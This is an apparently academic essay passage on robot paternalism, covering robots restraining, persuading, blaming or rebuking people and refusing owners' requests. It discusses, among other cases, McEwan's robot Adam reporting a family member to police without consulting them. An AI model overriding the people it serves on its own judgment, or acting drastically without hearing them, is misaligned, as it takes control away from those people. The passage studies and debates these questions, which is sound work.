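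If a sign or a law can be insulting in this way, so can a robot that holds Tom back. The insult most plausibly comes from the people who built or deployed the robot, so it doesn't depend on whether the robot can think badly of anyone. They decided in advance, without meeting Tom, that a man in his position should not have the final say. This may be worse than what Rachel does, since she at least listened to him first. But it may also be less personal, because the company did not single Tom out as incompetent. Ho thinks people could reasonably resent those who use robots "to tyrannise us in the name of our own good".

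Darwall gives a different account, though he admires Shiffrin's. The daughter could try to stop her parents by persuading them that she would be better off making her own decisions about food. Or she could demand that they leave the choice to her. Darwall thinks adults have the authority to make such a demand, within limits, and to hold others accountable for complying with it, if only by complaining. Her parents could acknowledge this authority by apologising. Even if they were right about the broccoli and acted out of love, they failed to respect her authority over her own choices.

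Darwall also denies that autonomy matters only as a good to promote. Suppose that seeing you interfere with one person would shock somebody else out of interfering with another. One interference would take place whatever you did, but the first person could still demand that you leave him alone. If this is right, a company cannot justify robots that overrule some people merely by showing that the robots prevent as much interference elsewhere.

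By Darwall's standard, a robot may do worse than a person. Its makers can program it to stop talking about broccoli when the daughter objects. But if it carries on, it cannot answer to her for what it has done, and she may not know who can. Nor would its apology express recognition of her authority. This is a serious drawback even if the robot's advice is excellent.

But one could also use Darwall's account to excuse the robot. On the summary in Korsgaard's *Autonomy and the Second Person Within* (2007), he holds that this kind of demand requires both parties to have authority in relation to each other, and the person addressed to be competent to respond and accountable for responding. If a mindless robot meets none of these conditions, the daughter cannot make a demand of it and it cannot wrong her by ignoring one, though the people who deployed it can wrong her. On this interpretation,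 being overruled by a robot is worse than being overruled by a person when those people are hard to find or refuse to answer, but not necessarily when a named operator has to hear the complaint and put things right.

### Crowds of robots, locked gates and Spooner

The robots in Ho's stories would still be disturbing in some ways even if they had feelings. If human wardens who were truly fond of Tom replaced the robots guarding him and stood on every corner, his position would be hardly less awful, and he might find their fondness suffocating. If he instead came across a single slow old robot, his situation would be much less horrifying.

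Locked gates have no feelings either, yet people mostly accept them. Suppose a council locks the gate to a high bridge at night because people have jumped off the bridge. Tom finds the gate locked and goes home. The gate has prevented him from doing what he wanted, and it cannot care about him, but few people would find this as awful as robots dragging him back. Lack of care therefore cannot by itself explain why the robots are so disturbing.

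A gate does differ from a robot in ways that matter. It shuts everyone out at the same hour, it does not follow Tom to the next bridge, and nobody can plead with it. A robot that asked Tom for his reasons and then restrained him anyway would appear to be judging him in particular, and he might feel cheated when he remembered that nobody had been listening. If that is what disturbs people, a robot that behaved more like a gate might be easier to accept than one that kept expressing concern for him.

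Spooner's case may not involve paternalism. The robot may have chosen to save him because it was more likely to succeed with him, not for his own good, much as a lifeboat crew might pick up the nearer of two swimmers.

The robot did disregard something that mattered to Spooner apart from his own good. Darwall distinguishes what benefits people from what they value, as when environmentalists work for results they will not live to see. He thinks that when people value something, others have reason to leave them free to pursue it. Spooner could object on this ground to the robot's choice, but the objection would apply equally to a human who made the same choice.

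### Stopping someone from doing wrong

Ho mentions that stopping people from doing wrong would count as paternalism if behaving morally contributes to their well-being. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) argues that coercion does not compromise autonomy if it prevents only unethical behaviour. He starts from the idea that an action must be explainable by the agent's reasons, and that those reasons must be coherent.

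Suppose a man lies just because deceiving someone is convenient. If everyone with the same reason lied, nobody would believe the lies, so they would no longer serve their purpose. Hooker thinks that choosing for a reason means endorsing the same choice for anyone who has that reason, so he concludes that the man's reasoning contradicts itself. On this view, the lie is not an exercise of agency, and preventing it takes no autonomy away from him. But the coercion must prevent only the unethical behaviour. You may grab a mugger's arm, but you may not tie up and gag someone to stop him from falsifying his tax return, because that would also prevent him from doing many innocent things.

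Hooker also allows interference that fits someone's own plan. If a man steps into the road to catch a bus and doesn't notice a car, you may pull him back, because his plan was to cross only if no car was coming. None of this depends on whether a human or a robot interferes. Hooker thinks that a machine without feelings can be an agent if people can reasonably explain its behaviour by reasons it gives, and that the same ethical principles apply to it as to humans. He in effect defends the equivalence thesis.

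These principles do not easily settle Tom's case. If Tom mistakenly believes that no treatment can relieve his pain, stopping him long enough to tell him otherwise is like pulling the man out of the road. If he knows the facts, Hooker's interference principle would apply only if his plan were unethical, and people have long disagreed about whether suicide is. Hooker also suggests that Tom has given implied consent to being stopped if he would coherently choose to stop someone else in exactly his circumstances. The robot could rely on this as much as Rachel could, but few people would coherently choose to have robots guard a man for the rest of his life.

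The interference principle is hard to accept in full. It implies that a robot could stop a competent man from telling his brother a convenient lie without compromising his autonomy, as long as it stopped nothing else. Barilan (2011), in *Respect for Personal Autonomy, Human Dignity, and the Problems of Self-Directedness*, argues that forcibly suppressing the irrational and self-harming acts of competent people offends their dignity. Hooker could accept this, since he says coercion may be unethical for other reasons even if it does not violate autonomy. In that case, showing that someone's plan is incoherent is not enough to justify a robot in stopping him.

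Hooker's principle is most convincing in cases like the mugging, where the victim's need for protection gives anyone a reason to step in. A robot that grabs the mugger's arm is protecting the victim, not acting for the mugger's own good, and it needs no human-relative reason. Ho's case for limiting robots' paternalism therefore doesn't count against robots protecting people from one another.

### Persuading and restraining

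A narrower version of Ho's argument holds. People who take part in human relationships owe each other goodwill and respect. This gives a human some reason to keep offering comfort or company to a stranger who has refused it, as long as the offer is sincere and the stranger remains free to refuse again. A robot without feelings lacks that reason, however kind its words are. This difference is enough to refute the equivalence thesis, even if the reason is weak and doesn't apply to a human who doesn't care. It may also be enough to permit the woman in the park to sit on the next bench in a situation where the robot should leave.

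The argument gives much less support to the claim that humans may use more force than robots. Once Rachel stops talking and takes hold of Tom, her goodwill conflicts with the respect she owes him, and her main justification is that he will otherwise die, which is equally true for the robot. Anyone who wants stricter limits on robots that restrain people will need other grounds, such as how hard they are to escape and whether anyone is accountable for what they do.

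## Can a robot acquire the standing to interfere?

Walter, a widower, has lived for six years with a household robot that plays cards with him and remembers his sister's name. One icy morning he sets out for his allotment, and the robot asks him not to go. He tells it to leave him alone. A neighbour who has spoken to him only twice before also asks him not to go, and he tells her the same. On Ho's account, the neighbour has some reason to ask again, because taking part in human relationships gives her a human-relative reason to show goodwill. The robot has no such reason, although Walter would miss it far more than he would miss her.

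Over six years, the robot might have gained the standing to interfere because Walter has grown close to it. He might also have given it permission, or it might be acting for a daughter who worries about him. Or the robot might have changed, and now really care whether he falls.

### Growing close to a robot

Ho considers the objection that owners could be close to their robots as people are to their dogs, which are not persons either. Owners would then have a closer relationship with their robots than with any stranger, and the robots would have the human-relative reason. He answers that dogs have feelings. A dog can be loyal to its owner, so it makes sense for the owner to be grateful. Walter's robot may wait by the door as a dog does, but it feels no loyalty to him.

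Ho adds that treating a robot as a person does not make it one. He compares the robot to an adopted child. Biological parents and children have reasons to look after each other from the start, but adoptive parents and children have them only once the parents have chosen to adopt. Similarly, humans have the human-relative reason towards each other by default, while a robot could have it only towards people who chose a relationship with it, which some people, like Detective Spooner, would never do.

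An adoptive mother may hold her son in the dentist's chair if a biological mother may, so a reason that begins with a choice can be as strong as one that doesn't. If Walter's robot is like an adopted child, then it has the human-relative reason towards him without having any feelings, which contradicts Ho's main argument. The comparison works better as a fallback. Even if robots could gain the reason from people who took them in, the robot in the park would still lack it towards the weeping man, and the equivalence thesis would still be false.

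People may not choose their relationships with robots. Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, describes elderly people who stroke and talk to Paro, a care robot that looks like a baby seal, although people with robot pets usually know that the pets are machines. Philosophers who decide an entity's moral standing by checking whether it has a certain property, such as the capacity to suffer, have to call this a mistake. Coeckelbergh objects that nobody can be certain about another entity's inner states or about which property matters. He would look instead at how a robot appears to the people who live with it, and he thinks that moral standing grows out of relations that people do not fully control.

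Coeckelbergh's account explains how Walter could have acquired a companion without deciding to. But how a robot appears to someone is a poor basis for letting it overrule him. Walter may see the robot as a friend while they play cards, and as a machine that won't be quiet when it keeps on about the ice. If its standing depends on how he sees it at the time, he can remove that standing by losing patience, which is when the robot would need it. If its standing depends on how he usually sees it, somebody else has to tell Walter which of his impressions counts. Coeckelbergh himself wants people to work out in particular encounters whether to regard robots as others who can call on us to respond.

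Danaher's ethical behaviourism avoids this difficulty because it bases a robot's moral status on what the robot does. The view concerns what we owe to robots, but someone could extend it to whether robots may interfere with us. Walter infers his neighbour's goodwill from her asking him twice, without observing it directly, and the robot can give him the same evidence by asking twice.

But whether the neighbour's asking shows kindness depends on what else Walter knows about her. If he found out that an insurance company paid her for every old man she kept off the ice, he would stop thinking of it as kindness. He already knows that a manufacturer built his robot to ask. The neighbour's parents also brought her up to ask, but they probably did it by teaching her to care about people, whereas the manufacturer could make the robot ask without making it care.

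Even if one of these accounts is right about what people owe to robots, it does not follow that robots may overrule people. Parents owe a newborn a great deal, but the newborn has no standing to tell them what to do. Conversely, a lifeguard may order a swimmer out of the water even though the swimmer owes her nothing special. According to the University of Washington's *Social robots deserve our appreciation, bioethicist says*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker suggests that we might think about a robot as we think about a majestic mountain or a starry sky, and treat it with respect because we value our relationship with it. Respecting a robot for that reason would not oblige us to obey it.

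A review, *Sven Nyholm, Humans and Robots*, reports Nyholm's view that we have no direct duties to robots until they develop an inner life like that of a human or an animal. Until then, he thinks, we should treat some robots with restraint out of respect for human beings and other beings with moral status. Walter's guests might therefore have to be gentle with his robot for Walter's sake, but this would not entitle the robot to a say in whether Walter goes out.

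Closeness may even be a reason to let a robot interfere less. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, propose a graduated kind of moral standing, with four tiers that depend on the relationship a system creates with its user:

- Calculators and search engines are tools and create no relationship that matters morally.
- Recommendation algorithms and other systems that adapt to a user belong to the next tier, and users should know how the system adapts to them.
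- If a system has a lasting memory and adjusts its emotional tone, its designers are accountable for the attachments that people form.
- Systems sold as companions for daily use are in the highest tier and call for what the proposal terms graduated moral consideration.

The duties in the proposal arise because a company has power over someone who is attached to its product, and the proposal does not assume that any of these systems is conscious. Pasandi and Pasandi cite a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, in which 3% said that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. They also cite a Harvard Business School study which found that users' mental health deteriorated after the company changed the app's personality. If the students were right about the app's effect, attachment can make a machine's interference more effective, and sometimes much more welcome. But Walter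 would still be attached to the robot after a software update changed what it used his attachment for, so his attachment is a reason to watch the manufacturer more closely.

An account of personhood drawn from African philosophy bears more directly on interference. In *Two Steps Forward*, Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022) base personhood on ubuntu, which emphasises social relationships and behaviour that supports them. They do not think that intelligence, or any other quality a being could have on its own, makes it a person, so they use the word differently from Ho. A sufficiently sociable robot could be a person in their sense. They discuss Adam, a robot in Ian McEwan's novel *Machines Like Me*, who lives with a family and reports one of its members, Miranda, to the police for lying under oath. She had lied to get the man who raped her best friend convicted. Adam's actions leave the family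 penniless and unable to adopt a boy they love.

The philosopher John-Stewart Gordon thinks Adam acted rightly and is clearly a person. Jecker and colleagues deny that he is a person, because he deliberately caused his family grief without giving them a chance to deliberate with him. This seems too strict as a test of personhood, since a human son who reported his mother without warning might betray her but would still be a person. It is more plausible as a condition on standing. Someone who claims a say in another person's life because they are close ought to hear what that person thinks before acting. Walter's robot might meet this condition if it listened to him and then let him decide, but it would then be advising him rather than overruling him.

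Jecker and colleagues also prefer a human to an equally sociable robot, other things being equal, because "we are human" and this connects us to other human beings. Aliens with no relation to humans would lack this reason. The reason resembles Ho's human-relative reason, but it concerns whom to favour when someone must choose, whereas Ho's concerns who may interfere.

Ho's best answer to the argument from companionship is that the human-relative reason is a reason to show goodwill, and a robot has none to show. Even if six years of cards had given Walter's robot that reason, the robot could never act on it. It may still have good grounds to press him about the ice, but a robot he had never met would have the same grounds.

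### Permission given in advance

Ho briefly considers owners who want their robots to interfere. He thinks the owner's approval then provides the reason to interfere, and since the owner is willing, "Clearly, this is not paternalism." He does not think trust alone amounts to approval. He may trust a doctor without giving her any right to override his decisions about his health, unless he chooses to become her patient. Walter may likewise trust everything his robot says about the weather without having agreed to let it keep him indoors.

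Suppose Nora wants to stop drinking. On Sunday she gives her robot a bottle of whisky and tells it not to return the bottle before the end of the month, whatever she says. On Friday evening she asks for it back. The robot refuses, and she says she has changed her mind.

Ho is right that the robot is carrying out Nora's will if what she wanted on Sunday is decisive. But if what she wants on Friday is decisive, the robot is overriding her will for her own good, which is paternalism by Ho's own definition. His reply covers cases where the owner is still willing when the robot acts, but not Nora's, which is the kind of case where people would most want such a robot.

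We can usually take back our consent. A patient who has agreed to a filling can raise her hand halfway through, and the dentist should stop if it is safe. Nora is an adult, and the whisky is hers. But she gave the instruction on Sunday because she expected to ask for the bottle on Friday, and a robot that gave in at the first request would be useless to her. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens safely, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. Few readers think the crew wrong him by obeying the earlier order.

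Whether the robot should give the bottle back depends on why Nora is asking and on what she agreed to. If she says she has had a dreadful day and needs a drink, she foresaw this, and her permission still seems to hold. She may instead say that her brother is coming to dinner and would like a whisky, which she probably wasn't thinking of on Sunday. Or she may have decided on Tuesday, when she was sober, that her drinking was never a problem. She may be wrong, but people are entitled to reconsider their plans, and it would be strange if she lost that right for a month because of one sentence on a Sunday. A setting she could cancel with a day's notice would come closer to what she wanted on both days.

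The robot's method matters too. Nora's request clearly covers keeping a cupboard locked, but it doesn't cover following her to the shop and standing in the doorway, even if that would serve the same purpose. Her permission also doesn't extend to her husband's beer.

Suppose Nora had given the bottle to her friend Grace. Grace would have had the same permission, and a safe with a timer could have done much of the same job. The authority comes from Nora, and she can lend it to a person or a machine, so permission does not show that robots have the human-relative reason. It does entitle them to interfere, which Ho can accept. But Grace and the robot may still differ when nobody can tell whether Nora's permission still holds. Grace can at least plead with her as a friend. The robot has only the permission and the good it would do, so it should give way sooner unless Nora is in serious danger.

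### Acting for someone who cares

Ho agrees that people can show care through a robot, but he denies that a robot's act on someone's behalf is morally the same as that person's own act. He is responding to the objection that robots are surrogates for the people who deploy them, so any paternalism is theirs. If that were right, it might not matter that Walter's robot has no goodwill, as long as his daughter sent it out of love.

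Ho imagines a father who buys his daughter the best care robot available instead of looking after her himself. The robot behaves just as a loving father would. Ho allows that some children might feel their father's love through the robot, but he thinks this girl could reasonably feel that her father does not love her enough. Even if the father sincerely believes the robot is the better parent, he should learn to do better himself, unless he has a good reason why he can't. Ho cites Noel and Amanda Sharkey, who listed several advantages of childcare robots but concluded that leaving children almost entirely to them was undesirable.

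The girl might be happy with the robot, but Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, argues that happiness does not settle such questions. He describes a future in which robots do all the caring for people in advanced old age and calls it a dystopia, because he thinks welfare has objective elements beyond happiness. Similarly, a daughter who never noticed her father's absence would still have received less care from him.

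The case shows that a robot is a poor substitute for a parent's love, but not that it cannot act on a parent's authority. A babysitter who doesn't love the girl may still send her to bed at nine because her father said so. If he leaves a reliable robot in charge for the evening instead, it seems to have the same authority. The girl in Ho's story objects to her father's years of absence, not to being sent to bed. So delegation justifies more than Ho suggests when the person delegating already has authority over the person the robot will overrule.

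Walter's daughter has no such authority over him. She may beg him not to walk on the ice, but she cannot order him to stay in, so she cannot authorise a robot to keep him in. She can, however, send him her goodwill through the robot, just as a bunch of flowers shows that the sender cares even if the courier has no interest in the sender or the recipient.

But Walter can refuse the flowers, and then somebody has to decide whether to offer them again. If the robot decides by itself, his daughter plays no part in the decision and may not even know that he refused. If it calls her and she tells it to ask once more, her goodwill is behind the second attempt, but the robot is doing little more than relaying her request. A robot acting by itself is therefore least able to rely on the human-relative reason after someone has refused help, which is when that reason would be most useful.

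Philosophers have had a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow (2016) adopts Thomas Nagel's idea that people must maintain an interpersonal relationship even with their enemies. On this view, whatever one person intentionally does to another should express an attitude to him as a subject, and not just to the situation. Sparrow says this relationship seems to be missing when an autonomous weapon selects a target, because in a sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die.

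Sparrow also replies that the weapon is a tool, and that the relationship is between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. The officer may not know who they are, but neither does someone who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. He therefore doubts that anonymity rules out respect. But he notes that the more people praise a machine for making complex decisions by itself, the harder it is to believe that it merely transmits someone's intention. He finally relies on shared social understandings. He argues that sending a robot to kill people treats them like vermin, just as mutilating a corpse expresses contempt even though the dead feel nothing.

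In a 2016 reply also called *Robots and Respect*, Jenkins and Purves think the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory, and that if it would be permissible to send soldiers, and autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians, then sending the weapons is consistent with respect. Sparrow's rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), defends the idea that some weapons are evil in themselves. He concedes in a note that only the most uncompromising philosophers would refuse to use such a weapon however many lives were at stake, but he thinks using it would be a moral tragedy even if it saved lives. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins's later *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* observes that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a human or a machine does the killing.

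Some of these points also apply to keeping an old man off the ice, though that is very different from killing an enemy. If a missile officer can have an attitude to people he has never met, a park authority can have goodwill towards its visitors in general, and a robot that offers them help can express it. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* suggests a limit, saying that people maintain respect to the extent that humans still make the decision. The park authority decided to offer help, but if its robot decides to persist with the weeping man, no person has considered him in particular.

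Sparrow's appeal to convention also creates a difficulty for Ho. Whether sending a robot to a sick father is thoughtful or insulting depends partly on custom, which can change. A family that sends a robot because it is less likely to drop him is hardly showing him contempt. People may come to see sending a robot as a thoughtful gesture, like sending flowers. The robot would not care about him any more than before, but he might more easily recognize his family's care in their decision to send it.

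### A robot that came to care

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that objections like Sparrow's are based on existing technology and do not rule out that AI might one day recognise and respect the people it affects. Ho's argument is similarly limited, since it does not apply to robots that are persons.

The argument might start to fail before Walter's robot became a person. The robots Ho has in mind lack emotions, feelings, consciousness and a sense of selfhood, but a robot might acquire some of these without the others. His reply about pets suggests that feelings matter most, since he thinks a dog's loyalty brings it closer to human relationships even though it is arguably not a person. Suppose Walter's robot had no sense of self but was as fond of him as a good dog would be. If it pulled at his sleeve on the icy step, it would be showing him goodwill, and that seems to count for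 something.

If the robot became a person, it would have the standing of a friend who had shared Walter's house for six years, which is more than the neighbour has but much less than a parent has over a child. That would not entitle it to overrule him whenever it liked. It would owe him respect, as his other friends do, and he could resent it if it bullied him.

It is hard to know when such a change has happened. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed after months of conversation that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Its replies included claims that it was aware of its existence and sometimes felt happy or sad. Researchers rejected Lemoine's claim because the model had learned to continue conversations from human examples. Pasandi and Pasandi note that Lemoine was convinced even though he was a trained engineer who understood how such systems work. They also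 cite a 2024 experiment with 1,163 participants, which found that people were more inclined to give an AI moral consideration if it had a physical body, behaved helpfully, made autonomous decisions or expressed emotion, all of which a manufacturer could build into a robot that felt nothing.

Researchers can also examine how a system works inside. In 2023 Patrick Butlin and colleagues drew up a list of indicators from leading scientific theories of consciousness. One is whether a system broadcasts information widely among its parts. They concluded that no AI system of the time met the criteria, but that future ones plausibly could. Pasandi and Pasandi object that the indicators cannot settle whether a system is conscious until somebody shows which theory is correct. In their 2026 paper, they call the barrier to verifying consciousness in machines "total" and recommend asking what duties a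 relationship creates, whether or not the system is conscious.

That may be a sensible way to regulate companion apps, but it does not help with Ho's question, because whether a robot may persist with the weeping man depends on whether its concern is real. The word "total" also seems too strong. If a robot met the indicators of several rival theories, that would be some evidence that it was conscious, though well short of proof. It is unclear how strong that evidence would be, or whether researchers would agree about it. Semler, for example, denied in 2025 that the AI systems she examined had any mental states.

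The earlier figures for the park give a rough idea of how much evidence the robot's makers would need. The good of comforting the man had a weight of 8, his autonomy 9, and the human-relative reason 2. If *p* is the probability that the robot really cares about him, the expected weight of its reasons to stay is 8 + 2*p*, which is more than 9 only if *p* is above 0.5. Ho treats reasons as facts, not probabilities, so this calculation is about what the makers could justify building, not what reasons the robot has. If the human-relative reason had a weight of only 0.5, even certainty would not be enough. Evidence that a robot is conscious would not by itself show that *p* is high, because a robot could feel pain and still not care about the man.

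## May a robot blame or correct a person?

People also interfere with one another by telling each other that they are behaving badly. Ho's 2022 paper uses the case of Will and his wife, Lizzy, who are arguing in a shopping mall about whether to buy a luxury item. Kate, a stranger, overhears them and tells Will that he should listen to his wife. He replies that it is none of her business. Ho thinks Will's answer is justified. If Kate had complained that the couple were shouting, Will could not have dismissed her so easily.

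### Blame and damaged relationships

Ho explains the difference between the two complaints with Scanlon's account of blame. On this account, you blame someone for an action if you think it shows something about them that "impairs one's relationship with him or her" and understand the relationship differently as a result.

Suppose a woman lends a friend her car, and he returns it with a dent and says nothing. Anyone who heard the story could judge that he acted wrongly. She blames him, in Scanlon's sense, when she concludes that he is less honest with her than a friend should be and sees their friendship differently as a result. She may stop lending him things, but she need not shout at him or even mention the dent.

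Whether this kind of blame is appropriate depends on who is blaming. If Will ignores Lizzy's opinion about a purchase, he may damage his marriage but not his relationship with Kate, so Kate would be meddling if she blamed him for it. The shouting, however, shows disrespect to everyone within earshot, including Kate, so she may object to that on her own account.

Ho then replaces Kate with a robot whose owner has sent it to the mall to shop. The robot tells the couple not to argue so loudly. Ho thinks this is inappropriate, although Kate could have made the same complaint. The robot is not a person, so the couple's noise does not disrespect it, and it has no interpersonal relationship with them for the noise to damage. The same would be true whatever they did, so Ho concludes that a robot's blame "always counts as meddling". Humans meddle too, as Kate did about the purchase, but they can form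 relationships that make another person's conduct their business, which Ho thinks robots cannot do. There is therefore always a pro tanto reason against using robots to blame people.

### Prying and empty rebukes

"Meddling" does not seem to quite fit the robot's complaint about the noise. When Will tells Kate to mind her own business, he is protecting a private matter, but shouting in a mall is not private. He would more naturally ask why a robot should care. Taken strictly, Scanlon's account seems to imply that the robot cannot blame Will at all, because it has no relationship with him to reconsider. Its complaint would be like a recorded message in an indignant voice. It could still humiliate someone, especially in front of other shoppers, so Ho may be right that people should not use robots this way. But then the fault is that the robot expresses a grievance it does not have, rather than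 that it pries.

Serious wrongs are a harder test. If Will hit Lizzy, nobody would accuse Kate of meddling when she condemned him, even though he had done nothing to her. Scanlon's account can explain this, because a man who hits his wife shows something about himself that gives even strangers reason to treat him differently. On Ho's view, a robot that condemned Will would still be meddling. A robot that shouted "Stop!" would not be, because that demand is meant to protect Lizzy, and it does not matter whether Will has disrespected whoever makes it. The robot would seem out of place only if it went on to tell Will that he was contemptible once Lizzy was safe.

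This helps explain how Ho's reason against blaming could matter in practice even if it is weak. A robot that can shout for help and call the mall's security staff will seldom achieve much more by adding contempt, and when a milder response would do nearly as much good, even a weak reason is enough to rule out blame.

### Other accounts of standing

People can lack the standing to blame for reasons unrelated to relationships. Ho mentions hypocrisy, as when a critic has done the same thing herself. One explanation is that critics must be committed to the rules they invoke. A robot that never raised its voice might then be better placed to complain than Kate, if she had just been shouting at her children in the car park. A behaviourist could treat the robot's reliable conduct as commitment. However, Champagne points out in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility* that a robot may act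 on one set of principles and cite another in its explanations, because the parts that produce good explanations need not be the parts that produce good performance. Its rebukes would then be poor evidence of commitment.

Perhaps a critic must instead be open to criticism in return. Kate can complain about Will's shouting partly because he could complain about hers. Champagne argues that no one can truly blame a robot, because it has no "skin in the game", or nothing vital to gain or lose by what it does. If he is right, a robot can criticise people without being open to criticism itself, so it fails this test too. Darwall's requirement of mutual authority would also exclude it.

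Kate may be right in her first remark that Will should listen to Lizzy, but he still seems entitled to tell Kate to keep out of it. This is hard to explain for a sceptic who thinks standing does not matter. On the sceptic's view, if the couple are too loud, they are too loud whoever points it out, and the only other question is whether pointing it out does any good. If the sceptic were right, robots could blame people as properly as anyone else.

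### Correcting someone without blaming them

Suppose a library robot that shelves books comes across a student talking on her phone in the silent reading room. The robot could tell her that the room is for silent work. It needs no standing to do this, as long as what it tells her is true and concerns her. But information can also be intrusive. A robot that interrupted Will and Lizzy to tell them their bank balance would be meddling, even if the figure was correct.

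The robot could also warn the student that the door she is leaning on has an alarm, since anyone who notices the danger may warn her. But if the robot warns her that she will lose her library card, that is a threat, and only someone with authority over library cards can properly make it.

Reminders vary in a similar way. If the student asked the robot to tell her when it was four o'clock, it is carrying out her wishes when it does. If it reminds her that she promised the librarian to stop making calls, it comes close to reproaching her, because she made that promise to someone else.

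A robot needs the least standing to refuse help, because refusing only requires the other person to do without it. If the student asks for a book that another reader has reserved, the robot can decline and say why. Owning a robot does not entitle anyone to its help in wronging somebody, though owners may feel they have a stronger complaint when their own robot refuses an order.

Blaming the student would mean drawing a conclusion about her from what she did, for example by telling her that she is selfish. The other responses need not do this. Advice given in advance avoids the problem because nobody has done anything wrong yet. Kim, Wen and colleagues (2023) studied such advice, using a robot that encouraged people to be honest before they had a chance to cheat.

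A robot might also have to judge that someone is at fault without telling them. *Blame, What is it Good For?* argues that an artificial moral agent needs blame as a social mechanism, and notes that deceptive people can lead even a perfect moral reasoner to do harm. If the student lied about the reserved book, the library's robot should perhaps check her claims next time. It could do this without rebuking her, so Ho's worry about robots that scold people would hardly apply.

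### Speaking for the librarian

The librarian has the standing to ask the student to take her call outside. If he sends the robot over with this request, the standing is still his. The robot doesn't need to be a member of staff to deliver the request, just as a printed sign doesn't need to be one to convey the library's rules. Miller's doubts about robots in institutional roles therefore don't matter here.

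Blame is harder to delegate than a request. On Scanlon's account, blaming the student requires someone to take her conduct to show something about her. A librarian who has watched her ignore three requests may conclude that she is inconsiderate, suspend her card and have the robot tell her. He has decided to change the library's relationship with her, and the robot only reports his decision. If the robot concludes by itself that she is inconsiderate and scolds her in the library's name, nobody at the library has blamed her yet, and the librarian may disagree when he hears about it.

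In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, Arnold and Scheutz ask whether a robot serves the person in front of it, whoever bought it or the wider community. They suggest that when these interests conflict, it may be more proper for the robot to withdraw from the exchange than to stand in for people or institutions that need to represent their interests directly. The library's robot could follow this advice by stating the rule and fetching the librarian if the student disputes it.

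The robot in Ho's example was at the mall on an errand and did not represent anyone there. A robot that belonged to the mall could ask Will and Lizzy to be quieter on the management's behalf without meddling. Ho's conclusion is therefore most convincing when applied to blame that no person has endorsed. Robots should still be able to pass on requests from people who are entitled to make them.

### Robots as demanding friends

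Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, think that a robot should sometimes answer an unethical request with a rebuke, even if doing so is impolite. They draw on Confucian ethics, which they interpret as an ethics of roles, where what people owe each other depends on whether they are, for instance, parent and child or two friends. In the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, a friend should tell you when you are going wrong, and fails in the role by merely pleasing you. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a robot that works or lives with someone for a long time should, as part of its role, help that person become morally better.

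They expect rebukes to work partly through shame. Mencius, an early Confucian philosopher, thought that everyone is born with a "heart of shame" that can grow into the virtue of righteousness. A woman whose robot rebukes her may blush and start thinking about what she asked it to do. With practice she should learn to question her own conduct and rely less on the robot's rebukes.

Zhu and colleagues limit their proposal in ways that bring it closer to Ho's view. They think a rebuke works best when the robot hears the request, before anyone has acted on it, and that the robot should blame someone only if this is likely to make that person reflect. They also think obligations of this kind are weaker towards strangers, so the robot in the mall would have much less reason to scold Will and Lizzy than to rebuke its own teammates.

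Ho would say that a robot that has worked beside someone for years still has no relationship with her that her conduct could damage, whereas Zhu and colleagues care more about whether the robot performs its role well. But a friend who may rebuke you for cheating must normally accept your rebukes too, and he risks losing your friendship if he is unfair. In *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, Elder considers a related objection from within Confucianism, that people should use the names of roles correctly and so perhaps nobody should call a machine a friend. Elder replies that Confucians understand persons partly through their roles, so ruling robots out from the start would beg the question.

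Zhu and colleagues also justify rebukes by the good they do, but doing good does not establish standing. A thief's lecture on honesty might reform a boy, who could still say that the thief was in no position to give it. The Confucian argument is better understood as a claim about a benefit that might outweigh Ho's pro tanto reason. The size of that benefit depends on how what happens when robots object to wrongdoing compares with what happens when they don't.

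### Experiments with objecting robots

Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested whether a robot could weaken people's norms by asking an innocent question. They recruited 60 people in the United States online and analysed the answers of 58. Participants watched a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a laboratory with two computers, one of which was running an experiment. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers.

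Half of them then saw someone tell the robot to knock over "the computer", and the robot asked whether it should knock over the one on the left or the one on the right. The other half saw the same exchange with "inspect" instead of "knock over". Both groups then repeated their ratings. The first group moved towards finding it permissible to knock over a computer by about one standard deviation more than the second group did (95% credible interval roughly 0.5 to 1.6). They also became more inclined to think that the robot considered it permissible.

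Jackson and Williams chose the question because existing dialogue software tended to clarify an ambiguous command before checking whether the command was acceptable. A listener can take "which one?" to mean that the robot is willing to obey, although the robot here had not agreed to do anything.

In the experiment, only the first group heard a person ask for the damage, so that request, rather than the robot's question, may have changed their minds, as Jackson and Williams acknowledge. A group that saw the same request followed by a refusal would have helped. Participants may also have inferred that the computers were not important, which would change their view of the facts but not their norms. And they gave their opinions straight after a ten-second video, so the experiment did not measure how long any change lasts or whether it affects what people do.

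Even if the robot's question caused the result, the lesson is that robots should check a command before asking for details. The experiment did not test refusals or rebukes, but Zhu and colleagues cite some evidence about them. Briggs and Scheutz found in 2014 that a humanoid robot's refusals and displays of distress could persuade people to abandon a course of action. In a 2015 experiment by Malte Jung and others, a robot's responses to a rude team member, such as "Whoa, man, that was inappropriate", made the group more aware of the rudeness. These studies found effects on what people did or noticed at the time, which is much less than the growth of a heart of shame.

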